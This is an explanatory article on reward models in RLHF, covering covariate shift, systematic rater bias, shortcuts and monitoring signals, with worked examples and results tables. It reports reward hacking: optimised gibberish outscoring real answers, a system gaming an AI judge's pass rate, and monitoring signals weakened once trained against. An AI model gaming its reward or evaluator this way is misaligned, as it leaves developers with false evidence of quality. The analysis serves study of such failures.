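# Covariate shift and systematic label error in monitoring reward models

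## How a reward model is trained, used and monitored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a user's prompt and an AI system's response and outputs one number, higher for better responses. Developers train it on human choices between responses, then use its scores in place of human judgement because people cannot read every response a language model produces during training. The scores can be wrong because the prompt-response pairs being scored are unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is called covariate shift, or because the people who made the choices erred in a consistent direction, which is called systematic label error.

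Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers now combine it with tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs a test on code. Learned preferences matter most where no program can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how, for open-ended tasks, developers also have an AI judge grade each response against a rubric of explicit criteria.

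### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may enter a flat without notice. The language model behind the chatbot is a policy, which means it defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. It is called the base policy before it is optimised against the reward model. Two responses are sampled from the base policy. Response A is long and confident, while response B is short and explains that the answer depends on the country. A rater reads both and picks A, and this choice is recorded as the label. The rater's reasons are not recorded, so the label is the same whether the rater chose A for its accuracy or its tone.

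Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected such choices on a large scale for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time.

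To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r̂(x, y) for the learned reward, the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,A) - \hat r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

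Equal scores predict an even split. A score 1 point higher for A predicts that 73 percent of choices go to A, and a score 3 points higher predicts 95 percent.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. If the current gap is 1 and the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Over many raters, these updates cancel out when 73 percent pick A, so the fitted gap summarises how often raters choose one response over the other. In practice, most pairs receive few labels, and the network must estimate the gap from comparisons of other responses with similar features.

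The Bradley-Terry formula allows for a good deal of disagreement among raters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 artificial labels from the Bradley-Terry model, using the scores of a large reward model as the truth. Of these labels, 33.6 percent favored the response with the lower true score or, in a tie, reversed the noiseless choice. Random label noise of this kind averages out as the data grow, but a consistent bias does not, and the formula has no term for it.

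The score has no natural zero. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* by adding an amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x. The c(x) cancels in the difference between any two scores, so the predicted choices stay the same. A score of 4 on the tenant's question and a score of 4 on a request for a poem therefore may not mean the same quality. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written example answers averaged zero, but this was a convention, and a monitor cannot judge a response by its raw score alone.

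Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing three quantities. The intended reward is what the developers want scored. The rater reward is what the raters' choices express on average. The learned reward is what the network outputs after training. Only the learned reward is available on demand. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealisation, which developers can approximate through expert review or independently written tests, though each has faults.

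### Training the policy against the score

The first use of the score is to change the policy itself. Developers want responses that score highly, but they also want the policy to stay near the base policy, which writes fluent text and produced most of the responses that raters compared. They measure the distance with the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. For each prompt the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

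$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The number β (beta) sets the optimisation pressure. A larger beta weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which pushes the policy harder towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as above. Zhao and Ouyang and colleagues put beta in front of the KL term instead, so their larger beta means less pressure. From here on, a larger beta always means more pressure.

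The ideal solution has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot bring any gain, so the score minus (1/β) times the log-ratio of new to old probability must be equal for all responses. Rearranging gives

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: multiply the base policy's probability by exp(beta times reward) and renormalise. The arbitrary c(x) drops out again, because it multiplies every response to the prompt by the same factor.

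Because of the exponential, small errors in the score can greatly change how often the policy gives a response. Suppose that one time in a thousand the base policy answers the tenant by citing an invented statute, and that this response scores one point above all the others, which score equally. At beta = 1, its share rises from 0.1 to 0.27 percent. With the same one-point gap, its share reaches 13 percent at beta = 5 and 96 percent at beta = 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about errors in combining raters' preferences: a flaw that looks minor when developers fit the reward can grow large once they optimise against it.

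No one computes this solution directly because there are far too many possible responses to list. Practical algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) repeatedly sample responses, score them, subtract a KL penalty and slightly adjust the network's weights. The formula describes the policy such an algorithm would produce if it ran close to convergence with a flexible enough network.

### Picking the best of N

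The second use, best-of-N selection, does not change the policy's weights. The system draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. N controls how strongly the output is optimized for reward, as beta does in the first use.

Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N selection also reweights the base policy. Let U be the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than a given response. Ignoring ties, selection multiplies that response's probability by N·U^(N−1). With N = 100, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. The result depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the exponential formula also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Both methods favor the invented statute. With a thousand draws, it has a 63 percent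 chance of appearing at least once, and it is selected whenever it appears.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base policy is at most log N − (N−1)/N. This bound is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

Both procedures redistribute probability among responses that the base policy could already produce. Wahi cautions that some of these responses can be so improbable under the base policy that nobody would see them in a realistic number of samples. Optimisation can make such responses common.

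### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in learned reward without a matching rise in intended reward, which may even fall. To observe it, researchers need a setting in which the intended reward is known. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the "gold" reward, was the intended reward by definition. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. With both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the smaller models' scores kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the decline came from imperfect learning from correct labels, not from mistaken labels.

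Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Choosing the top-scoring candidate favours responses that the reward model overrates, and this effect strengthens as the number of candidates grows. They also describe cases in which true reward, instead of rising and then falling, improves throughout, declines from the start, or dips before it recovers.

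Some definitions require intended reward to fall. Aouad and colleagues use "overoptimisation" this way, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as requiring the true objective to degrade. The broader definition is better for monitoring because it also covers cases where quality stays the same. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate given by an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, had not changed. The scorer was a prompted judge rather than a reward model fitted to comparisons, but a team monitoring only the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that the system had improved at its task.

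Inaccurate scores need not lead to reward hacking. If the learned reward exceeded the intended reward by the same constant everywhere, it would still rank all responses correctly, and optimising it would do no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

### What a monitor can record

A monitor is any procedure, automatic or human, that checks training or deployment for signs of trouble. During training, it can use more than the average score.

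| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Topics, wording, similarity to earlier data | Whether the responses are good |
| Responses | Length, format, style, content | Which features deserve their reward |
| Scores | Average learned reward, spread, extreme cases | Whether the intended reward moved too |
| Internal activations | How the reward model or the policy represents a pair | Whether an unusual representation is a bad one |
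| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved from the base policy | In which direction it moved |
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | How well the reward model predicts raters' choices | Whether the raters chose well |

KL divergence is the standard measure of policy change, but a coarse one. Wang and colleagues note that it reduces every change to a single number, so a shift towards flattery looks the same as any other shift. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL but affect neither the learned nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. The invented statute is an example of such a small change. Raising its frequency from 0.1 to 13 percent of answers moves the policy by only half a nat on that prompt, well under the ceiling for best-of-16. KL values also can't be compared across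 methods. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it.

Activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes a pair, provide more detailed information, and several of the alarms that Wang and colleagues survey check them for outliers. Wang and colleagues also note that any training-time signal may lose its value as evidence once developers use it to decide when to stop training or add it to the training objective, because the policy then comes under pressure to satisfy that signal too.

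Held-out accuracy compares the reward model with human labels, which express the rater reward. It is therefore not a direct test, although its use of human judgement makes it look the closest to one. If the raters who favoured confident answers to the tenant also supplied the held-out comparisons, a reward model that has learned the same preference will pass.

The table omits the intended reward because it cannot be measured directly. Gao and colleagues could plot the point where the gold reward began to fall only because they had built the gold reward themselves. A developer training a real assistant sees the learned reward rise and can compare it only with estimates that require further human effort. Which signals could show that a rising score no longer tracks the intended reward?

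## Two ways for a reward model to be wrong

A rising score can part from the intended reward at two points. The reward model may fail to predict what the raters would choose. Or it may predict them well while the raters choose against the developers' wishes. Write r*(x, y) for the intended reward and r_H(x, y) for the rater reward, with H for human. The error of the learned reward is then a sum of two terms:

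$$\underbrace{\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\hat r(x,y)-r_H(x,y)}_{\text{learning error}}+\underbrace{r_H(x,y)-r^*(x,y)}_{\text{label error}}$$

The equation is true for any r_H, because r_H appears once with each sign and cancels. It is useful because the two terms behave differently. Learning error can grow where there are few training comparisons, and better data can reduce it. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters does not change label error, which can be large even on the most familiar inputs.

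Scores have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, so the equation only makes sense for the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. The intended reward also needs a scale, and a convenient one is the log-odds that raters would prefer one response to the other if they judged exactly as the developers wish.

In the earlier example of the tenant's question, response A is long and confident, and response B is short and careful. Suppose that raters who applied the developers' standard would pick A 30 percent of the time, which is an intended gap of −0.85. The actual raters pick A 60 percent of the time, a gap of +0.41, and the trained network outputs a gap of +0.90. The network overrates A by about 1.75 points, of which 0.5 is learning error and 1.25 is label error.

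The terms can have opposite signs, so they can cancel. If the network had output −0.20, its total error would have been only 0.65, because it had not yet learned the raters' preference for confidence. Further training on the same raters' choices would then move the gap towards +0.41, which would improve held-out accuracy but nearly double the total error.

Alignment researchers often make the same distinction in words, between raters who rewarded the wrong thing and a model that failed to predict the raters. Some add a failure that neither term covers, in which the policy ends up pursuing something other than the reward model's score. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for the raters' mistake, and others only for the model's. The broad definition used here covers both. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) combine all the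 error in one term. This is enough to describe the damage, since optimisation favours an overrated response whatever the reason for the overrating, but monitoring requires separating the two errors because they have to be looked for in different places.

### Covariate shift

Zhao gives the standard statistical definition of covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For a reward model the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the rater's choice. The raters would judge any given comparison as before, but the comparisons are now different ones. (Statisticians also speak of "label shift", a change in how common each label is. It has nothing to do with biased raters.)

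New inputs alone do not make a reward model's scores wrong. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse one case in which they do, where no setting of the network's weights reproduces the human reward exactly. Training then finds the best approximation on the base policy's responses, but a different approximation would be best on the optimised policy's responses. This difference remains even with unlimited training comparisons.

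As a toy example, suppose raters value an answer of ℓ hundred words at 4ℓ − ℓ² points, which peaks at 200 words. The base policy writes answers spread evenly around 100 words, and the reward model can only learn a straight line in length. Least squares gives a slope of 2 points per hundred words, which fits decently in that range. If the policy then drifts to 400 words, the reward model scores its answers 6 points higher than a 100-word answer, while the raters would score them 3 points lower. The best-fitting line around 400 words slopes downwards, and no number of labels at 100 words would reveal that.

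A more flexible network could learn the curve if its training data included some long answers. The data may lack them even though the support of the base policy includes every possible response, since a language model gives each one a positive probability. A response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a data set of 100,000 comparisons, so low density can cause errors even where the support is complete.

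*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly pure case of learning error. The researchers used reinforcement learning to search for text that a reward model scores highly, whether or not the text meant anything. Their main target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, and gave answers written by GPT-5 an average score of +17.48. Two versions of the search found gibberish that averaged +33.64 and +43.78, and in the second version all 800 outputs outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. No rater would prefer such strings, so the label error is close to zero and nearly all of the gap is learning error.

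Random strings averaged −3.42 and none beat the GPT-5 answer, so text does not score highly just for being unusual. On a second reward model, they averaged −7.94, against +8.12 for GPT-5. The training data had barely constrained the score across a vast range of nonsense. Most of it scored low, but the search found rare strings that scored far too high. This shows that a leading reward model has errors this large and that a strong enough search can find them. Zhang and colleagues ran the search without a KL penalty, so their result does not show that ordinary RLHF would end in gibberish.

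### Systematic label error and random noise

Raters disagree and make mistakes, but most of these errors average out over many labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes both harmless and harmful errors in one synthetic experiment. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Simulated annotators judge by the true difference between two items plus a random term centred on zero, while a simulated teacher judges by weights biased in one fixed direction. Given enough labels, a learner can recover the direction of the true weights from the annotators, but it recovers the biased weights from the teacher.

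Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way in which human raters could come to lean together. They hypothesise that people who label under sustained psychological strain start to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers response A, let strain add δ to it, and let a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters. The share of choices that go to A is

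$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 0.03, so a comparison that should split evenly splits 53 to 47. Adding raters does not change this shift, but it does reduce random error. If n raters choose independently, the observed share typically misses its expected value p by √(p(1−p)/n).

| Independent labels on the comparison | Typical random error | Shared bias |
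|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 3 points |

With 100 labels, the bias can't be distinguished from sampling noise. A 95 percent interval around an observed 53 percent runs from 43 to 63, which includes the correct value of 50. With 10,000 labels, the interval runs from 52 to 54 and excludes 50, so the extra data make the developer confident in a wrong answer. A reward model that fits the 53 percent exactly gives A an unearned advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. That is small for one comparison, but it may recur across a class of prompts.

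The values of f and δ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes the choices of preference raters. The evidence they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where working conditions are better documented. But the arithmetic holds for any preference that raters share, including sycophancy, the preference for answers that agree with the user.

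Raters who work for one vendor share instructions, schedules and material, so their errors may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics, in which N raters in groups of m, with correlation ρ inside each group, are equivalent to N/(1+(m−1)ρ) independent raters. A thousand raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 48 independent ones. In their model, the correlation doesn't change the 3-point bias, but here it raises the typical random error from 1.6 to 7.2 points.

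The distinction between random and systematic error is less clear for a developer who keeps the same vendors. Suppose the thousand raters come from five vendors. No matter how many more raters the developer hires from those five, the random error will fall from 7.2 points to no lower than 7.1, because the rest comes from the way the five groups happen to lean. Only adding new vendors would average that out. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends on the pool of raters from which the developer keeps drawing.

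Random guessing by raters can also cause systematic error in a reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than simple ones. Suppose 70 percent of attentive raters prefer the accurate answer to a hard question, but 40 percent of all raters find the question too hard and guess. The accurate answer's share falls to 62 percent, and its fitted advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.49. The accurate answer still scores higher because the guesses favor neither answer. But the model now rewards accuracy on hard questions too little relative to a pleasant tone, which raters can judge without guessing, and more labels from the same raters will not correct this.

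### The four combinations

Neither fault implies the other. The table crosses them, with one response to the tenant's question in each cell.

| | Raters judge such responses soundly | Raters share a bias about such responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar pair** | A short answer explains that the rule depends on the country. Raters prefer it to a wrong answer, and it scores well. No fault. | A fluent answer presents one country's rule as universal. Raters like its certainty, and the reward model has learned to agree. Label error. |
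| **Unfamiliar pair** | A string of broken code and punctuation. Raters would reject it, but the reward model scores it highly. Learning error under covariate shift. | A forty-page legal memorandum with invented cases, unlike anything in the training data. Raters who cannot check the cases would be impressed, and the reward model overrates it even beyond that. Both faults. |

Showing the same raters the response next to a better one can, in principle, distinguish learning error from label error. If the raters disagree with the reward model, the fault is learning error. If they agree with it and the developers still object, the fault lies in the labels. The fluent answer in the upper right cell is an awkward case because the reward model correctly predicts the raters' preference.

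### Change over time

A biased label also differs from concept drift, which is a change over time in the right judgement of the same input. Zhao lists the general form as concept shift, a change in the rule that links inputs to labels. If a new law lets landlords enter without notice from January, an answer that deserved a high score in December no longer does, even though the prompt and response are the same. The rater reward can also drift, for example when a developer issues new instructions.

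Label error can stay constant over time. If raters favoured confident answers on the first day of data collection and favour them just as much today, comparing this month's labels with last month's will not reveal the bias. The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose has this gap. It tests for drift in raters' choices within sessions and over the calendar, and treats stable choices as evidence against their hypothesis. In their own equation, however, a constant f and a constant δ produce labels that are stable and biased. Stable choices are therefore evidence against strain that builds up or comes and goes, but they do not rule out that the workforce was under the same strain throughout.

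### Shortcuts: right labels, wrong feature

A reward model can also be wrong when every label is correct and the training data are plentiful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this can happen because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even in the limit of infinite data. Some of these functions rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlated with favorable labels in training but does not make a response good.

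In Zhao's minimal setup, one core feature always determines the right label, and a spurious feature matches the label with a probability that varies across settings. If the match rate is 95 percent in training, a model that uses only the spurious feature is 95 percent accurate on held-out data from the same source. The same model does no better than chance where the match rate falls to 50 percent, and is wrong nine times in ten where it falls to 10 percent. If the match rate is the same throughout the training data, nothing in those data shows that the feature is unreliable.

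The best-known demonstration uses simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) took three tasks with a known true reward: touching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated comparisons of robot movements from the true reward, so the labels contained no errors, and trained small reward networks on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the true reward.

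| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task the learned reward rated the failing policy above the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward networks rather than the optimiser. In the feeding data the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the direction, and the optimised robot carried the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the touching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the optimised arm folded up and spun.

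When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, performance on the touching task improved drastically. This did not help with the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Random noise in the preferences made the policies worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Under two of the four kinds of noise, it equalled or exceeded the accuracy reached with perfect labels. So noise that averages out in a single comparison can still push a network towards the wrong feature.

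In the decomposition, a shortcut counts as learning error, because the raters would object if asked about the spoon behind the head. It deserves a separate name because more data of the same kind may not fix it. The experiment does not fully isolate the shortcut, because optimisation also caused covariate shift by driving the robots into states that were rare or missing in training. The shortcut determined which way the score was wrong, while the covariate shift made the error large.

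The origin of a learned flaw is often harder to determine in language models. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat length, tone and sycophancy alike as shortcuts. They divide the features of a response into spurious ones and ones that carry the desired traits, and assume that the intended reward depends only on the latter. A shortcut can then be detected on test data in which the spurious features no longer correlate with the chosen responses. This works well if raters chose long answers because short ones left out important qualifications. But if raters like length for its own sake, they will keep choosing long answers in the test data, so the correlation will remain.

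The same uncertainty applies to a case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Apologies may have merely accompanied better answers in the training data, or the raters may have liked apologies. The score looks the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. The first problem requires comparisons in which apologies are not correlated with quality, while the second requires different judgements.

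### Reward hacking as distribution shift

Some writers describe all reward hacking as distribution shift. Zhao says it can be viewed this way because optimisation requires scores in regions that the preference data barely constrain. Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift combined with a model that cannot represent the human reward. The description fits the gibberish, much of what happened to the robots, and the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which had no label error.

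It leaves out the upper right cell of the table. Suppose optimisation makes the fluent, overgeneralised legal answer three times as common. The distribution of responses has shifted, but each of those answers closely resembles many that raters compared, and the reward model scores it as they would. The learned reward rises while the intended reward falls, and unfamiliar responses are not the cause.

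Ackermann and colleagues define success as a high return under the human reward, so their analysis does not count a gap between what the raters prefer and what the developers want as an error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this gap in its objection that reward models learn human approval instead of human benefit. A perfect correction for distribution shift would reduce the learning error to zero on every response the policy produces, leaving only the label error.

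## Which distribution counts: prompts, responses or pairs

Learning error tends to grow where a reward model meets unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor has to settle what counts as familiar. The phrase "in-distribution" can refer to the prompts, the responses, or the two together. A reward model scores a pair, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, accordingly write its input distribution as a product:

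$$p_\pi(x,y) = D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here D is the distribution of prompts and π is the policy. During training, developers keep drawing prompts from the same source, so D stays fixed while every update changes π. The KL divergence between two distributions of pairs splits along the same line:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\|p_{\text{old}}) = \mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{new}}\|D_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\|\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

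In RLHF the first term on the right is zero, so the whole shift comes from the second. Optimisation raised the share of answers to the tenant's question that cited the invented statute from 0.1 to 13 percent, but the prompts did not change. A monitor that compared only prompts would have detected no shift at any step.

After deployment, the prompt distribution D can change while the policy π stays fixed. For example, tenants in a new country may start using the chatbot after the developers freeze the policy. The reward model then scores new prompt-response pairs, because new questions bring new answers. If the prompts are in-distribution, new prompts are not a source of unfamiliar pairs, but training can still create them by changing π.

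### Common prompts and responses in uncommon pairs

Checking the prompts and the responses separately can still miss a change in how they are paired. Suppose half the users ask whether a landlord may enter without notice for a routine inspection, and the other half ask the same about a burst pipe. The policy always answers either "No, the landlord must give notice first" or "Yes, no notice is needed here". Suppose also that the first answer is right for inspections and the second for burst pipes. The base policy gives the right answer 98 percent of the time. A faulty update then makes it choose between the two answers at random.

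| Share of all pairs, before → after | "No, notice first" | "Yes, no notice needed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine inspection** | 49% → 25% | 1% → 25% | 50% → 50% |
| **Burst pipe** | 1% → 25% | 49% → 25% | 50% → 50% |
| **Total** | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | |

Each question and each answer is as common as before, so a monitor that checked prompts and responses separately would detect no change. But the share of mismatched pairs has risen from 2 to 50 percent, which shifts the distribution of pairs by 1.27 nats.

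A reward model that weighed each answer against its question would score the mismatched pairs low, but some reward models do not do this well. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took comparisons that an 8-billion-parameter reward model had trained on and replaced each prompt with other prompts from the same data. The score gaps between the two responses stayed centred on their original values. Some gap is legitimate, since a fluent answer is better than a garbled one whatever the question. But the gaps should shrink, because two answers to some other question should mostly be about equally useless.

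Mao and colleagues trace the fault to the training data. The space of possible responses is so large that a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The network can then lower its loss by learning which response looks better, without using the prompt. To measure how far this has gone, they look for a single gap g(A, B) that does not depend on the prompt and that accounts for the average preference:

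$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x',A)-\hat r(x',B)-g(A,B)\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The average runs over the prompts x′ that the two responses might answer. If A leads B by 2 points on every prompt, g is 2 and the preference doesn't depend on the prompt. If A leads by 2 points on half the prompts and trails by 2 on the other half, and the two halves are equally likely, g is 0 and the preference depends entirely on the prompt. The method assumes that the prompt-independent and prompt-dependent parts add together, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every reward model.

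In one experiment, they copied half the examples in a preference dataset and added an instruction to each copied prompt, asking for the shortest or longest possible response. They chose the instruction so that the response that had lost the original comparison should now win. The additions contradict the original labels only for a network that ignores the prompt. A small reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 52.0 to 46.4 percent when it trained on the enlarged data. Giving priority to comparisons with a small prompt-free gap brought it back to 51.6. These accuracies are close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about good reward models, but it isolates the mechanism. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also conclude that ordinary training has difficulty separating preferences that depend on the prompt from features such as length and format.

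A monitor can also test directly whether a response fits its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder designed to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. The paper uses the decoder to train better reward models, but a monitor could use it to flag mismatched pairs, such as a response that seems to answer a question about a burst pipe when the user asked about an inspection. This test would miss false answers that are on topic.

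### An early test that shifted each part separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) shifted prompts and responses separately and together. They studied a single reward model, which OpenAssistant had built on DeBERTa, a text-reading network much smaller than today's language models. The reward model had to pick the better of two summaries of a text, with the text as the prompt and the summaries as the responses. The English data came from a dataset the model had trained on. To create a shift, they machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

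| Texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the alarm | Misclassified at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Translating the texts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, translating the summaries by 6.6, and translating both by 7.9. The calibration column shows the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy, which LeVine and colleagues calculated by sorting the comparisons into ten bins by confidence. Confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the model's preferred summary. If the model is 80 percent confident on a hundred comparisons, it should get about 80 right. The gap was large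 even in English. Translating the texts narrowed it slightly, and translating the summaries widened it.

To vary the shift more gradually, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with increasing probability. Accuracy fell as more words changed, again faster for summaries than for texts. Changing the texts hardly affected calibration. Lightly changed summaries made it worse, because accuracy fell before confidence did and the reward model became overconfident. With heavily changed summaries, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the unchanged English. Translation had about the same effect as changing roughly 15 percent of the words, which LeVine and colleagues tentatively attribute to the many languages in DeBERTa's original training data.

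The last two columns of the table describe an alarm that reads nothing but the two raw scores. Its "energy" is

$$E = -\log\big(e^{\hat r(x,A)}+e^{\hat r(x,B)}\big)$$

and a high value marks a comparison as unusual. AUROC is the probability that the alarm ranks a randomly chosen shifted comparison as more unusual than a randomly chosen unshifted one, so 50 percent is chance. At 63.1 percent the alarm could barely pick out shifted texts. It did better on summaries and best when both had changed. All of these are poor for practical use: with the threshold set so that the alarm classified 95 percent of one group correctly, it misclassified between 60 and 72 percent of the other.

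Judging by the formula, one reason for the weakness is that the energy depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary. The alarm also treats high-scoring responses as familiar. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that outscored GPT-5 answers, and the alarm would rate that gibberish as more familiar than those answers.

LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes resemble any real-world shift, and they doubt that the original preferences still hold once most of the text is scrambled. They leave other models, and changes of style or subject, to later work. Machine translation can also reverse a preference if a clumsy translation makes the better summary the worse one.

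The small drop in accuracy on translated texts may mean that the reward model understood the French, or that it judged the summaries largely on their own. The word-change experiment favours the second explanation. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the text it summarises, yet even when the texts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers had expected. The apparent robustness to shifted prompts may therefore be the same neglect of the prompt that Mao and colleagues found.

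### Newer tests

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also separated new prompts from new responses, using newer networks and a cleaner standard of correctness. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied all the labels, so its ranking was correct by definition. The training responses came from 17 language models. The researchers tested the reward models on new prompts, on responses from four language models of other families, or on both.

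They report accuracy for comparisons of two responses and Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, for comparisons of four. If no scores tie, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of response pairs in the right order, so this conversion puts all the results on one scale.

| Reward model | Same prompts, same response models | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
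| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
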